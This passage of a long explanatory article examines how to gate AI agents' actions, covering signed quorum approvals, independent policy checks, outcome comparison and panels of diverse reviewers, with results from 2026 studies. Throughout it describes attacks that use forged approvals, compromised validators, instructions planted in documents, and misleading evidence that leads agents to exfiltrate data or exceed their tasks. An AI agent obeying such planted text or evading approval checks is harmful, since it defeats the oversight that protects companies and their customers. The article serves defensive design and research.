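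A larger test covered 206 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks. Without a check, 492 incorrect results were saved. Cancelling a task whenever a tool reported an error reduced that to 276, but also discarded 21 correct ones. EffectMatch saved no incorrect results and kept all 618 correct ones. The approved results came from earlier correct runs, which made the test easier. The test shows that the comparison works when someone supplies the right answer, but writing that answer for a new task may be the hard part.

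Some firewalls let administrators prepare a new configuration and inspect it before it takes effect. For the port change, *A* would contain one new rule for port 8443, and the gate could discard the prepared configuration if it contained any other change. Many outside services have no such stage. For example, a payment provider may accept a request and lose the connection before confirming it. EffectMatch can record that result as indeterminate and stop the workflow from paying again, but it can't reverse the first payment if it went through.

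Outcome checks also miss actions that don't change the data. Wang's scope failures involved reading data that the approval did not cover, and reading changes nothing that EffectMatch would compare. The argument failures changed what the agent saved, so an outcome check might have caught them, although nobody has tested this. Each check covers one approved result, so it can also miss a series of separately permitted actions that together do something forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem.

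## Checking permission again, independently of the approval

An attacker who obtains Amara's and Carla's signing keys can sign an approval for any port, with a matching hash, a new nonce and today's date. That approval would pass the signature, quorum and binding checks. To block the change, the system needs a policy check whose result doesn't depend on what the approvers signed.

An independent policy check relies on the company's rules and on data that the agent can't alter. For example, it might block any change that opens a billing service port to an address missing from the company's partner register, no matter how many people had approved it. In September 2026, Safin and colleagues measured what a check like this adds to a signed approval.

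### An experiment with a compromised reviewer

The test system's Supervisor, which was ordinary code, sent each task to a Researcher that retrieved documents, then to a Validator that approved or rejected the task, and then to an Executor that could change a database of 1,000 email records. The Researcher and the Validator used the same model, Gemma 4 31B.

The researchers wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran each with three random seeds, so every condition had 108 safe and 72 unsafe trials. With the defence on, the Executor acted only if the approval came with a signed, single-use token for that task and a separate policy check permitted the action. With the defence off, it accepted any approval. Two measures kept the reviewer's failures apart from the system's:

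- Unsafe Action Rate = unsafe tasks whose action ran ÷ all unsafe tasks
- Judgment Bypass Rate = attacked unsafe tasks in which something skipped or displaced the Validator's real review ÷ all attacked unsafe tasks

| Attack | Defence | Unsafe Action Rate | Judgment Bypass Rate | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised Validator | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Compromised Validator | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
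| Forged approval in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Forged approval in a document | On, with Observer | 0% | 4.2% | 7.4% |

The compromised Validator was a routine that approved everything, so the 100% bypass rate followed from the test's design and is not evidence of how easily an attacker could take over a reviewer. In the test, every unsafe action ran without the defence and none ran with it. With the defence in place, a company that tracked only how many unsafe actions ran would count zero and might never notice that its reviewer was approving everything.

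The forged document still made the Validator suspicious of safe tasks when the defence was on. The drop from 59.3% to 49.1% is probably chance, because the token and policy checks act only after the Validator has approved something, so they can't make it less suspicious. The 95% interval for the 49.1% is also wide, from 28% to 70%.

The Observer, an extra call to the same model, removed claims of prior approval from the Researcher's summary before the Validator read it. The number of safe trials wrongly blocked fell from 53 to 8. The Validator also approved three unsafe tasks, up from none, but the Executor's checks stopped all three. The researchers think the Validator had been rejecting tasks out of general suspicion, and that once the forged claims were gone, it judged more tasks on their merits and got a few wrong.

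### Which part of the defence stopped the attack

Safin and colleagues then repeated the compromised-Validator attack with only one half of the defence switched on at a time, using an attacker who held the signing secret. The token check alone gave no protection, because an attacker with the secret can make a valid token for any task. The policy check never reads the token, so forged tokens didn't affect it, and on its own it stopped everything that the full defence had stopped.

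Signatures are still needed, because an attacker without the secret couldn't have made the token. The researchers left that case for future work, and they ran this comparison with only one seed.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. In the main experiment, the policy was a copy of the safe and unsafe labels used to grade the results, so it was bound to block every unsafe task that reached it. The researchers then wrote a second policy without using the labels, listing which actions could touch which resources, and it also let no unsafe action through. But they wrote both policies and all the tasks, whereas a company has to write rules for requests it hasn't seen and will make mistakes. The researchers also list the small number of tasks, the single model and design, and the conspicuous forgery as limits.

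A separate experiment supports the basic result. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) gave five small models tasks involving files, calendars, email and payments, and planted malicious instructions in what they read. He saved each request a model made and submitted it unchanged under several kinds of credentials, so no defence could look better only because the model happened to make safer requests in that run.

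The models requested 2,054 actions outside their tasks. With broad credentials, which didn't limit the action, 1,649 of them ran and the other 405 failed for unrelated reasons. With credentials limited to the task's own actions and resources, none ran, and no permitted request was blocked. Hagverdiyev notes that correctly enforced limits should produce this result. He also supplied the limits himself, so the experiment shows that the right limits help but not how to write them.

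### Rules that depend on a quorum

The policy in the Safin experiment permitted or prohibited an action regardless of who had approved it. The company's rule for port 8443 is different, because the change is acceptable only if two of three approvers agree. A fuller version of the company's policy would be:

- An action may run if and only if no prohibition covers it, and either a standing rule permits it or it has a quorum.

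A gate can check prohibitions and standing rules without looking at any approval. But it can't determine whether a quorum exists without reading the approval records, so here the policy check depends on the same records that an attacker would forge. Suppose the attacker controls the agent, and the gate verifies signatures:

| What the policy requires | Attacker has only a false tally | Attacker has two approvers' keys |
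|---|---|---|
| Prohibited, whoever approves | Blocked | Blocked |
| Permitted with two of three approvals | Blocked | Runs |
| Permitted without approval | Runs | Runs |

All 24 unsafe tasks in the Safin experiment belong in the top row, so the finding that the policy check provided all the protection doesn't carry over to the middle row, which covers the actions quorums exist for. There, a check that accepts properly signed approvals adds no protection against someone who can sign them.

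A company can still limit the damage by attaching prohibitions to the actions that need a quorum. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives a sample policy in which a purchasing agent needs a person's approval for invoices above $10,000 and can't approve any above $50,000. Someone who forges the approval can get at most $50,000 from one invoice, and only for a vendor in the company's register. The firewall rule could similarly limit a quorum to registered partner addresses, so that stolen keys couldn't open the port to the whole internet.

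Limits on single actions don't stop an agent from repeating them. In one of Hagverdiyev's pilot runs, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice, and the task limits allowed it because each payment was within them. A forger could get around the $50,000 cap by submitting several invoices that are each within it, so the gate also needs to keep a running total that the agent can't reset.

Rules that send a decision back to a person depend on approvals in the same way, even when nobody forges anything. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote 140 standing rules for an agent. Only 26 settled a decision in advance, and the rest told the agent to ask. Users had approved 133 of the 148 actions that ran despite going beyond the agent's task.

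### Getting approvals from their source

When a rule depends on a quorum, the check must get the approvals from a source other than the agent. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a design in which the agent may pass along an approval's identifier but can't supply or change its contents. Trusted software fetches the approval record from the service that issued it. The component that makes the change then checks that the approval is still in force, covers this exact change, and rests on facts that are still true.

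It makes these checks in the same indivisible step as the change, because an approval can lapse while the agent is working. If the approvals and the firewall belong to different systems, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation, which the firewall uses up as it applies the change.

Santos-Grueiro found 17 published flaws of this kind, all since corrected, in three agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained usable after something it depended on had changed, such as a rewritten script. He also tested coding agents that lost permission to publish to a live system without notice. A service that checked only the software being published accepted all 12 unauthorised releases, while one that also checked whether the agent still had permission accepted none. In 11 of the 12 cases with the second service, the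 agent then published to a test system it had permission to use.

A gate can fetch genuine records and still wrongly allow a change if it combines them carelessly. Suppose a quorum approves the port change for version 7 of the firewall's configuration. After the configuration moves to version 8, the approvers sign a second approval and then withdraw it, but nobody withdraws the first. A gate that checks separately for "an approval still in force" and "an approval for the current version" will find both, although neither approval meets both conditions. Santos-Grueiro prevents this by requiring every fact the gate checks to refer to the same approval, and has a machine-checked proof that the rule works in his model.

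The proof assumes that the approval service is honest. If an attacker can make that service issue approvals, the gate will fetch false records even though it queries the correct service.

### What a quorum may and may not waive

Some company rules, such as a ban on firewall changes on Fridays, block changes that are usually a bad idea, and two informed people may reasonably make an exception. Other rules protect someone who has no vote, such as a customer or a court, or prevent harm that nobody could undo. If approvers could waive those rules, anyone who forged their approvals could waive them too.

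HashiCorp sells software for managing computer infrastructure. *Enforcement Levels* describes three settings in the company's policy tool, Sentinel, for what happens when a proposed change breaks a rule. An "advisory" rule produces a warning. A "soft mandatory" rule blocks the change unless someone with the right permission overrides it, and the override leaves a record of who did so. A "hard mandatory" rule blocks the change and no one can override it, so the only way around it is to remove the rule.

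Amazon Web Services (AWS) makes a similar distinction for stored files. According to its *Locking objects with Object Lock*, users with a special permission can delete a file locked in "governance" mode before its lock expires. In "compliance" mode, not even the account's most powerful user can do so without closing the whole account. AWS suggests testing a retention period in governance mode first, which is sensible because a mistake in a rule that nobody can waive is hard to undo.

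According to the same guide, a request to delete a file in governance mode must explicitly ask to bypass the lock, but the AWS web console includes that instruction by default. Someone with the permission who clicks "delete" therefore overrides the lock, possibly without deciding to or remembering that it exists. A quorum that waives a rule should have to sign a record naming that rule. Otherwise, Amara and Carla might approve port 8443 on a Friday and find out later that they had also suspended the ban.

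For a prohibition to hold, the software must also give it precedence over permissions. In Cedar, an open policy language, one matching rule that denies an action overrides any number that allow it. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes using Cedar to check agents' tool calls. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) has a comparable design that applies the most restrictive result from all applicable rules, so adding a rule can't make the result less strict. If the gate treats a quorum as one more permission in such a design, approvals can't cancel a prohibition, whether they are real or forged.

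Designs differ in how they handle actions that no rule mentions. Cedar denies them, while *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) sends them to a person for review. Review is more convenient when a company is still adding tools, but it lets a quorum permit something that the policy's writers never considered. Denial seems the better default for firewall changes.

A veto gives less protection than a rule that no quorum may waive. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), certain reviewers can stop a change however many others approve it. If security had a veto over port 8443, the network team and the service owner couldn't outvote it. But a veto is still a vote, so an attacker can get past it by blocking its delivery or using the security lead's key. The system must therefore wait for an answer from everyone who has a veto instead of treating silence as agreement.

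If no quorum can override a prohibition, a forger may try to delete the prohibition instead. Changing the policy should therefore require at least as much authority as the riskiest action it governs, and the agent should not be able to change it. *ActPlane* (2026) does let agents write rules, because they often know details of the task that a central team doesn't, but it requires that those rules never weaken constraints set by a higher authority.

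Emergencies need a separate route. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes one in which a human operator signs an emergency request under a separate policy, and the system raises an alert and permanently records the override. Agents can't access the credentials for this route, and no ordinary approval can trigger it.

### How a check stops being independent

A policy check can depend on the agent even when it runs as separate software. Some systems write a policy for each task by reading the user's request before any tool runs. In long tasks, software condenses the conversation to save space, and the policy generator may read a summary that planted text has influenced. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) found that the policy follows the summary even though the summariser and the policy generator both work as designed. With the researchers' own gate in place,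 no attacker's action completed in 40 attacked runs.

Using a second language model as the check has a similar weakness. *Kairos* (2026) applies fixed rules first, then has a separate decision-maker judge any actions the rules don't settle against the user's task. The paper acknowledges that this decision-maker reads untrusted content, so an attacker can try to persuade it too. Refusing every action the rules don't settle makes the system safer but limits what it can do. For an action that needs a quorum, a refusal does little harm because the approvers can still decide.

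The data behind a rule can also become outdated. O'Reilly recounts ForcedLeak, a flaw that the security company Noma disclosed in Salesforce's agent platform in September 2025. Text that an outsider typed into a web form could make the agent send customer data to another site. The destination was on Salesforce's list of trusted sites, but its registration had lapsed, and Noma's researchers bought it for about five dollars. A firewall check that relies on a register of partners has the same weakness if nobody removes the addresses of former partners.

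The check also has to run. Uchibeke notes that his system can be bypassed unless the agent's platform calls it before every tool call, which nobody can prove from the checking code alone. Putting the check in the component that holds the firewall password removes most of that uncertainty.

### Permitted steps that together break a rule

In the main example of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so an honest approver who sees only that request will probably agree.

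The researchers' answer, which they call consequence-oriented approval, starts with a record of events that the agent can't write. Trusted software logs each tool call with its actual arguments and effects, and tracks which files came from which sources. If a new file draws on several inputs, the record keeps all of them as its ancestors, even if the agent used only one. Before a risky action, a monitor compares the combined effect with the user's original restriction and returns one of three results:

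- unknown = the record is too incomplete to judge the action
- violation = the record is complete and the action would break the policy
- allowed = the record is complete and the action would not break the policy

For report.csv, the monitor finds raw invoice rows among the file's ancestors and reports a violation.

The researchers tested the monitor as a gate by comparing it with a setting that approved every action, which is roughly what a successful forger achieves. An agent using Llama-3.1-8B caused unauthorised effects in 52 of 120 attacked runs without the gate and in 6 with it. Completed harmless runs fell from 104 to 100 of 120 with the gate. A second agent, using Qwen3-8B, had similar results.

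The record of earlier events accounts for much of this. In a separate test on 80 violations that could be detected only from the history, the monitor caught 69, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of previous steps. It caught 60 when attacks were adapted to evade it and 51 when part of the event record was missing. Many real tools don't report everything they do, so a company's results may be closer to the last figure.

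The history can also span several agents, such as when one reads a confidential file and another sends the email. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a policy engine that observes all of an organisation's agents for this reason. *ActPlane* moves enforcement into the operating system, because checks on single tool calls can't detect violations of rules about the order of events or the flow of data.

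Firewall changes can combine in the same way. One approved change might let a partner reach a test server, and a later one might let the test server reach the billing database. Each could be reasonable alone, but together they give the partner a route to the database. The gate may not need the history to catch this, because it could work out every route the full set of firewall rules would allow and compare those routes with the policy. Files are harder to check this way because a spreadsheet usually doesn't show where its rows came from.

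The same record can help honest approvers. In a study with 80 volunteers, people approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt, 32.5% when they saw the user's restriction and a full log in time order, and 24.2% when the screen also stated the combined consequence and linked it to the relevant events. Most of the improvement came from showing the restriction and the log. The further drop with the consequence statement could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of these two screens.

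Unknown results are the hardest to handle. When part of the record was missing, blocking all of them cut the completion rate for harmless tasks to 76.7%. The researchers suggest sending these results to a person, with a statement of what is missing. By contrast, according to HashiCorp's *Sentinel Policy Check is hard failed on Soft mandatory Policies*, nobody can override a rule that HashiCorp's tool failed to evaluate, even if they could have overridden it after an ordinary failure.

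The right approach probably depends on which rule the gate couldn't check. If a quorum could have waived that rule, two approvers who know what is missing can reasonably decide. If no quorum may waive it, the gate should refuse, because otherwise an attacker could get around the rule by hiding part of the record and forging the approvals.

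## When the approvals are genuine but the approvers were misled

Suppose no keys have been stolen, but an outsider edits the billing service's wiki page to say that the company's risk committee cleared partner traffic on port 8443 in March, after a clean security scan. The committee never discussed it. Amara and Carla both look up the page, find it convincing and sign the change on their own phones. Both signatures are valid and cover the right action, and company rules allow the change with two of three approvals. Every check works as designed, and the gate opens the port.

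In this case, the approvers gave real approvals because they relied on a forged record. A hash of the evidence wouldn't have exposed the forgery, because it shows only that the evidence hasn't changed since they read it.

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) defines this kind of failure. "Honest" means only that the approvers followed the procedure by logging in, signing once and replying on time. In the paper's example, several reviewing agents consider giving a deployment account write access to a live system. All of them read the same evidence and sign correctly, but the change they approve breaks an isolation rule.

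A gate that looks only at identities, signatures and votes provably cannot rule out misled approvers passing an unsafe change. The proof compares two situations with identical signed records, one where the change is safe and one where it isn't. The gate receives the same input in both, so it must make the same decision. To tell the situations apart, it needs something besides the votes, such as a trusted verifier, independently supported evidence, or a measured limit on how often approvers go wrong together.

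### What a shared mistake does to the error rate

In the earlier example, three approvers who each made unrelated mistakes 10% of the time gave a two-of-three quorum an error rate of 2.8%. Now suppose that a shared false record misleads all three in 5% of cases. In the other 95% they make only their own unrelated mistakes:

- total error = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *e*
- 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 0.0766, or 7.66%

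Here *c* is the chance that the shared record misleads everyone, and *e* is the chance that unrelated mistakes produce a quorum. About two thirds of the total now comes from the shared record. Changing the number of approvers has very different effects on the two parts:

| Rule | Unrelated mistakes only | With the shared false record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2.80% | 7.66% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 5.81% |
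| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 5.26% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.15% | 12.74% |

Larger majorities reduce *e* but not *c*. Three or four people rarely make the same mistake by coincidence, but a page that misleads three approvers will also mislead the fourth. The total therefore approaches 5% but never falls below it. He and Yu prove the general version for copies of one model. If a hidden cause makes all the copies approve a bad change, and their votes are enough for a quorum, the risk is at least the probability of that cause.

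The last row shows that the quorum gets worse if a company adds approvers but still requires only two votes, because more people could supply the second mistaken approval.

These rates are invented, and the 5% case assumes that the record misleads everyone who reads it. Stricter rules help somewhat when the deception is imperfect. If the record misled each approver 90% of the time, a two-of-three quorum would fail 97.2% of the time when the record was present, while a rule requiring all three approvals would fail 72.9% of the time.

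*The Honest Quorum Problem* also gives conditions for choosing *k*, the number of votes required from *n* approvers. Let *a* be the number of approvers an attacker might control, *m* the number of others who might wrongly approve the same bad change, and *u* the number who might fail to approve a good one:

- *k* > *a* + *m*, so that a bad change can't get enough votes
- *k* ≤ *n* − *a* − *u*, so that a good change still can

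In the paper's made-up example, seven copies of one model have *a* = 1, *m* = 5 and *u* = 2. The threshold *k* must be seven to block bad changes, but a good change is guaranteed only four votes, so no value of *k* works. A mixed panel with *m* = 2 and *u* = 1 can use a five-of-seven rule.

Measuring *m* is difficult. A company would have to test its approvers on past cases with known answers, and a few hundred cases can't establish a failure rate as low as one in a million. He and Yu suggest that the results should typically expire after 30 days, or sooner if a model, tool or document collection changes. This testing takes a lot of work, and an attacker can still make the results obsolete by choosing an unusual case.

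### How one false claim spreads, and what hiding votes would prevent

Approvers can also mislead one another. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents in the workflow came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks they tested, every agent did, even in some with a reviewer or quality-assurance role.

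Their explanation is repeated exposure. In their model, each colleague who repeats a claim has a separate chance of persuading an agent:

- chance of adopting the claim in one round = 1 − (1 − *b*)^*r*

Here *b* is the chance that one colleague's message persuades the agent, and *r* is the number of colleagues repeating the claim. For groups in which agents talk to each other directly, the best fit was *b* = 0.37. At that value, three colleagues persuade an agent 75% of the time, even if all three got the claim from the same place. Agents rarely abandoned the claim afterwards, with a fitted recovery rate between zero and 2.5% per round.

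How far a false claim spread also depended on where it started. In two frameworks with a central coordinating agent, a false claim that started with the coordinator reached every agent. When it started with an ordinary worker, it reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. For an approval workflow, this suggests that the summary sent to all the approvers needs the most care. Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections are harder, but their measure counts the contaminated work that existed before the correction, which would grow with time anyway.

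One filter splits each message into single claims and blocks any that contradict claims it has already confirmed. Depending on the setting, it either marks other new claims as unverified or checks them against outside evidence. It kept a planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. These tests covered data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge, so the rate may not carry over to approvals.

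A simpler measure is to hide every vote until all the approvers have voted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates two causes of false consensus among agents. They may make the same mistakes because they share a model or instructions, or they may conform to what the others seem to think. Hiding votes can prevent conformity but not shared mistakes.

Hiding votes until everyone has voted is easy to run, since a server can hold them back, but everyone has to wait for the slowest approver. Approvers also can't warn each other, so if Ben knows that the committee never met in March, Carla won't hear it from him before she votes. One compromise is to reveal the votes and allow discussion only when they differ, then ask for new votes. Votes can't be hidden this way if approvers must sign in a set order, because the second approver knows that the first agreed.

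None of these studies measured how many wrong approvals hidden votes prevent. Hidden votes wouldn't have helped in the wiki example, because Amara and Carla each read the same page alone and never discussed the change.

### A panel of different models

If approvers fail together because they are copies of one model, the obvious remedy is to use different models. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, built a system that does this for changes to databases, access rights and other infrastructure. An agent submits a proposed change with a record of the observations and reasoning behind it. The system picks two, four or seven agents to review the change, using more for riskier changes. These reviewers run on different models and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator.

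Each reviewer works in an isolated environment, can't carry out the change, and signs a vote tied to the exact proposal and evidence. The system weights the votes by how reliable each reviewer has been, and reviewers in some roles can veto the change. Before the change runs, the gate independently determines which reviewers the system should have picked, so a compromised vote collector can't choose friendly ones.

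Its evaluation used 500 synthetic scenarios, 100 to set the weights and the other 400 to produce the results. One kind of unsafe scenario involves opening administrative ports to the public internet.

| Who reviews the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A quorum using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
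| The full panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| The panel with generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |

The quorum using one model did no better than a single agent checking its own work, which fits the arithmetic. The full panel approved about two unsafe changes in 600 trials. Removing the specialised roles raised unsafe approvals to 14.8%, which suggests that roles mattered as well as models, although the researchers call that comparison preliminary.

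The benefit of using different models is less certain than the table suggests. The one-model quorum used only a small, fast model, while the full system could also draw on two frontier models, so part of the gap may come from stronger reviewers. The scenarios also weren't designed around false evidence. The researchers labelled each change by applying rules to the system state and evidence supplied with it, so the facts needed to spot a hazard were generally available. The 0.3% therefore comes mostly from reviewers who had good information, unlike Amara and Carla.

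The researchers resampled the recorded votes with increasing correlation between reviewers' mistakes. Unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% with no correlation to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5 and 8.4% at full correlation.

The delay and expense were modest. The median delay ranged from 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes to 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones, and the model calls cost between about half a cent and eight cents per change. A company also has to keep measuring how reliable its reviewers are, and may have to send internal data to several model providers.

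Models from different suppliers can still make the same mistakes, since they may have learned from much of the same text. He and Yu cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed together, and more recent work in which polling language models amplified their shared misconceptions. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, every reviewer also reads the same record of evidence from the proposing agent, so a false committee decision in that record would reach the whole panel.

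### Separate sources of evidence

He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, address that weakness by counting sources of error instead of approvers. Their measure, the Structural Epistemic Cut, works like this:

- cut = the smallest number of faulty sources that together reach enough approvers to form a quorum

In the wiki example the cut is one, because the page reached both Amara and Carla. The attacker needed only that page to get two honest signatures, rather than having to compromise two approvers. If all three approvers relied on separate sources, the cut would be two.

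It can be hard to tell whether sources are separate. Two approvers might use different dashboards that both read from one database. The cut is two if the dashboards are counted as the sources, but only one if the database is. He and Yu prove that neither discovering a shared source nor adding approvers without requiring more votes can raise the cut. The cut covers only the sources someone has thought to list. Even a high cut doesn't make an action safe, because approvers with separate sources can still make the same mistake by coincidence.

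The researchers also designed a controller that applies the measure twice. It first chooses approvers whose planned sources are separate. After they vote, it checks what each of them actually read, and if it can't establish where some material came from, it treats the source as shared. If the cut is too low, it refuses the change, and the company must then get new votes based on different evidence or change the voting rule.

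In simulations of a two-of-three rule with one faulty source, the quorum approved 97.3% of unsafe changes when three copies of one model shared that source. Three different models sharing it did little better, at 96.8%. When each approver had its own source, the rate fell to 6.7%, even with three copies of one model, because the faulty source misled only one approver and a second approver had to err independently. When only one approver had a separate source and the faulty source reached the other two, the quorum still approved 86.7% of unsafe changes.

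The reviewers in these simulations were random draws with error rates set in advance, not language models, so the results confirm the arithmetic but don't show how real models behave. The simulations assumed that different models are about equally likely to accept a false record, but one real model might detect an oddity that another missed.

The 6.7% also leaves out the added risk of using more sources, since any of them may be false. Suppose that each of three separate sources has an independent 5% chance of being false, and that a false source misleads whoever reads it. Each approver's error rate then rises from 10% to 14.5%, and a two-of-three quorum errs 5.7% of the time, compared with 7.66% for one shared source. Requiring all three approvals lowers the quorum's error rate to 0.3% with separate sources, but only to 5.1% with a shared one.

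Stricter rules also block more good requests. If each approver wrongly refuses 5% of good requests, a two-of-three rule blocks 0.7% of them and a three-of-three rule blocks 14.3%. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* suggests ways to limit this for AI reviewers, such as letting a reviewer that is still under evaluation vote but not block, and watching for reviewers whose verdicts look unusual.

To find out how real models behave, He and Yu wrote a benchmark of 120 tasks, 80 unsafe and 40 safe. Each task has three sets of evidence from different systems, and any accurate set is enough to judge the change. In the unsafe tasks, one set is false. The planned comparison uses one model or three, with shared or separate evidence, and no reviewer sees another's evidence.

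One group of tasks comes close to a forged approval. An agent requests extra access, and the ticket summary cites an emergency that never happened. Separate evidence comes from the incident system's own record and the directory that manages access rights. In another group, about network rules, a security scanner's report omits an alert about unrestricted incoming traffic. The researchers had finalized the tasks and procedure but hadn't yet run them on language models, so nobody knows how much separate evidence helps real AI approvers.

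Separate sources will probably cost more than separate models, because a company needs several systems that can each answer the same question and must track what every approver read. He and Yu give no figures for this. Against a deliberate forger, the benefit also depends on who can edit the sources. For example, one employee's stolen login may be enough to change both a wiki page and a ticket comment, even though they look like separate sources.

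### Someone who checks the original system

In the firewall example, Ben could check the scanner's own results and the committee's minutes instead of reading the wiki. This is the most direct remedy, since the false page can't affect what he finds there. But under a two-of-three rule, Amara and Carla can form a quorum without him, so if the page misleads them both, the total error rate stays at 7.66% despite his check.

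Ben's approval has to be mandatory. Suppose the rule requires him and at least one other approver, and he still makes unrelated mistakes 10% of the time. The false page now causes a wrong approval only when Ben errs too, which reduces its contribution to the wrong-approval rate from 5% to 0.5%. Including the cases without a false page brings that rate to about 2.3%. This calculation assumes the scanner and the minutes are accurate, and nobody has measured the benefit with real approvers.

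The main drawback is delay. He and Yu compared the few seconds their panel needs with human review times of 12 minutes at the median and 45 minutes or more for the slowest 5%. They assumed those figures rather than measuring them, and tracing a claim to its source could take longer than an ordinary review. Every change can also be held up when a mandatory checker is ill or asleep, so the company needs at least one trained substitute.

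An approver who reads only the agent's summary hasn't checked its claims. The approval screen could help by linking each important claim to the system it came from and asking Ben to record what he found there.

When a record can settle a question, as with the committee's decision, software can look it up faster than Ben can. His time is better spent on questions that no record can answer, such as whether the partner still needs the connection. He can find that out by phoning the partner on a number that didn't come from the ticket.
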